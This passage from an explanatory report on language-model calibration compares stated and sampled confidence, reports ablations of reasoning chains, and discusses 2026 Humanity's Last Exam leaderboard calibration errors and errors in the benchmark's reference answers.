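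| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Removing the alternative answers from the model's reasoning worsened calibration the most, although accuracy hardly changed. The edited text keeps only what supports the final answer, so a reader would find it more convincing. The model's stated confidence seems to depend partly on the doubts and alternative answers in its reasoning.

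Two further experiments support this. When the researchers cut the chains off at different points, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on, while the non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement. When they put three examples of such reasoning in GLM-4's prompt, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing a reasoning model to continue after it had finished did not reliably improve its calibration.

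Yoon and colleagues and Nakkiran and colleagues can both be right because they measure different things. The earlier model gives the correct answer in 60% of its responses to each question and has a sampled ECE of 0.40. Suppose it now reasons before stating its confidence, and we read one response to each of 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 60 responses, of which 54 are right, and 15% in the other 40, of which 6 are right. Its stated ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated by that measure, even though it is badly underconfident when measured by sampling.

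Sampled confidence averages over all the chains of thought the model might write, while stated confidence comes at the end of one chain and can take that chain's mistakes and checks into account. *CALIBER* (2026) uses this distinction in training. The model states one confidence before reasoning, with a target based on a group of responses, and another afterwards, with a target based on the individual response.

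Stated and sampled confidence may still be related. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) suggests that a model may have to explore its possible answers in writing, much as repeated sampling does, before it can summarize its confidence reliably. The two main studies don't test this. Nakkiran and colleagues used step-by-step prompts only for mathematics and did not measure stated confidence, while Yoon and colleagues did not measure sampled confidence. Measuring both on the same reasoning models and questions would be more informative than comparing the published results.

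### Leaderboard scores in 2026

The most widely reported calibration figures for commercial models come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, the benchmark by Phan and colleagues. They are RMS errors based on stated confidence. Scale AI's results of May 1, 2026 included these models. The last column gives the error an equally accurate model would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | RMS error if always 100% sure |
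|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

Several of these developers have since released newer models. The less accurate models have the largest errors, but much of that difference would exist even if every model were always certain, so comparing models of similar accuracy is more informative. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro has a much lower error than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But a low error on this leaderboard does not prove that a model's confidences are informative, as the earlier comparison of o3 with random confidences showed.

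Two results for nearly the same model show why a calibration error should be reported with its method. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had an accuracy of 34.4% and an error of 46% on the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also found a stated-confidence error of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 on this benchmark, but at an accuracy of 20.5%. The two errors match by coincidence, since the first is an RMS error from single responses and the second is an ECE from percentages averaged over 50 responses on a subset of the questions.

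Errors in the benchmark matter more as models improve. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partially replicated the finding. At that error rate, a model calibrated at a confidence of 0.9 would look overconfident by 0.27 on these questions.

The team now maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which Phan and colleagues list as updated on September 17, 2026. This version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Corrected reference answers should lower the measured overconfidence of strong models, while harder questions should raise it, so calibration errors from the two versions aren't directly comparable.
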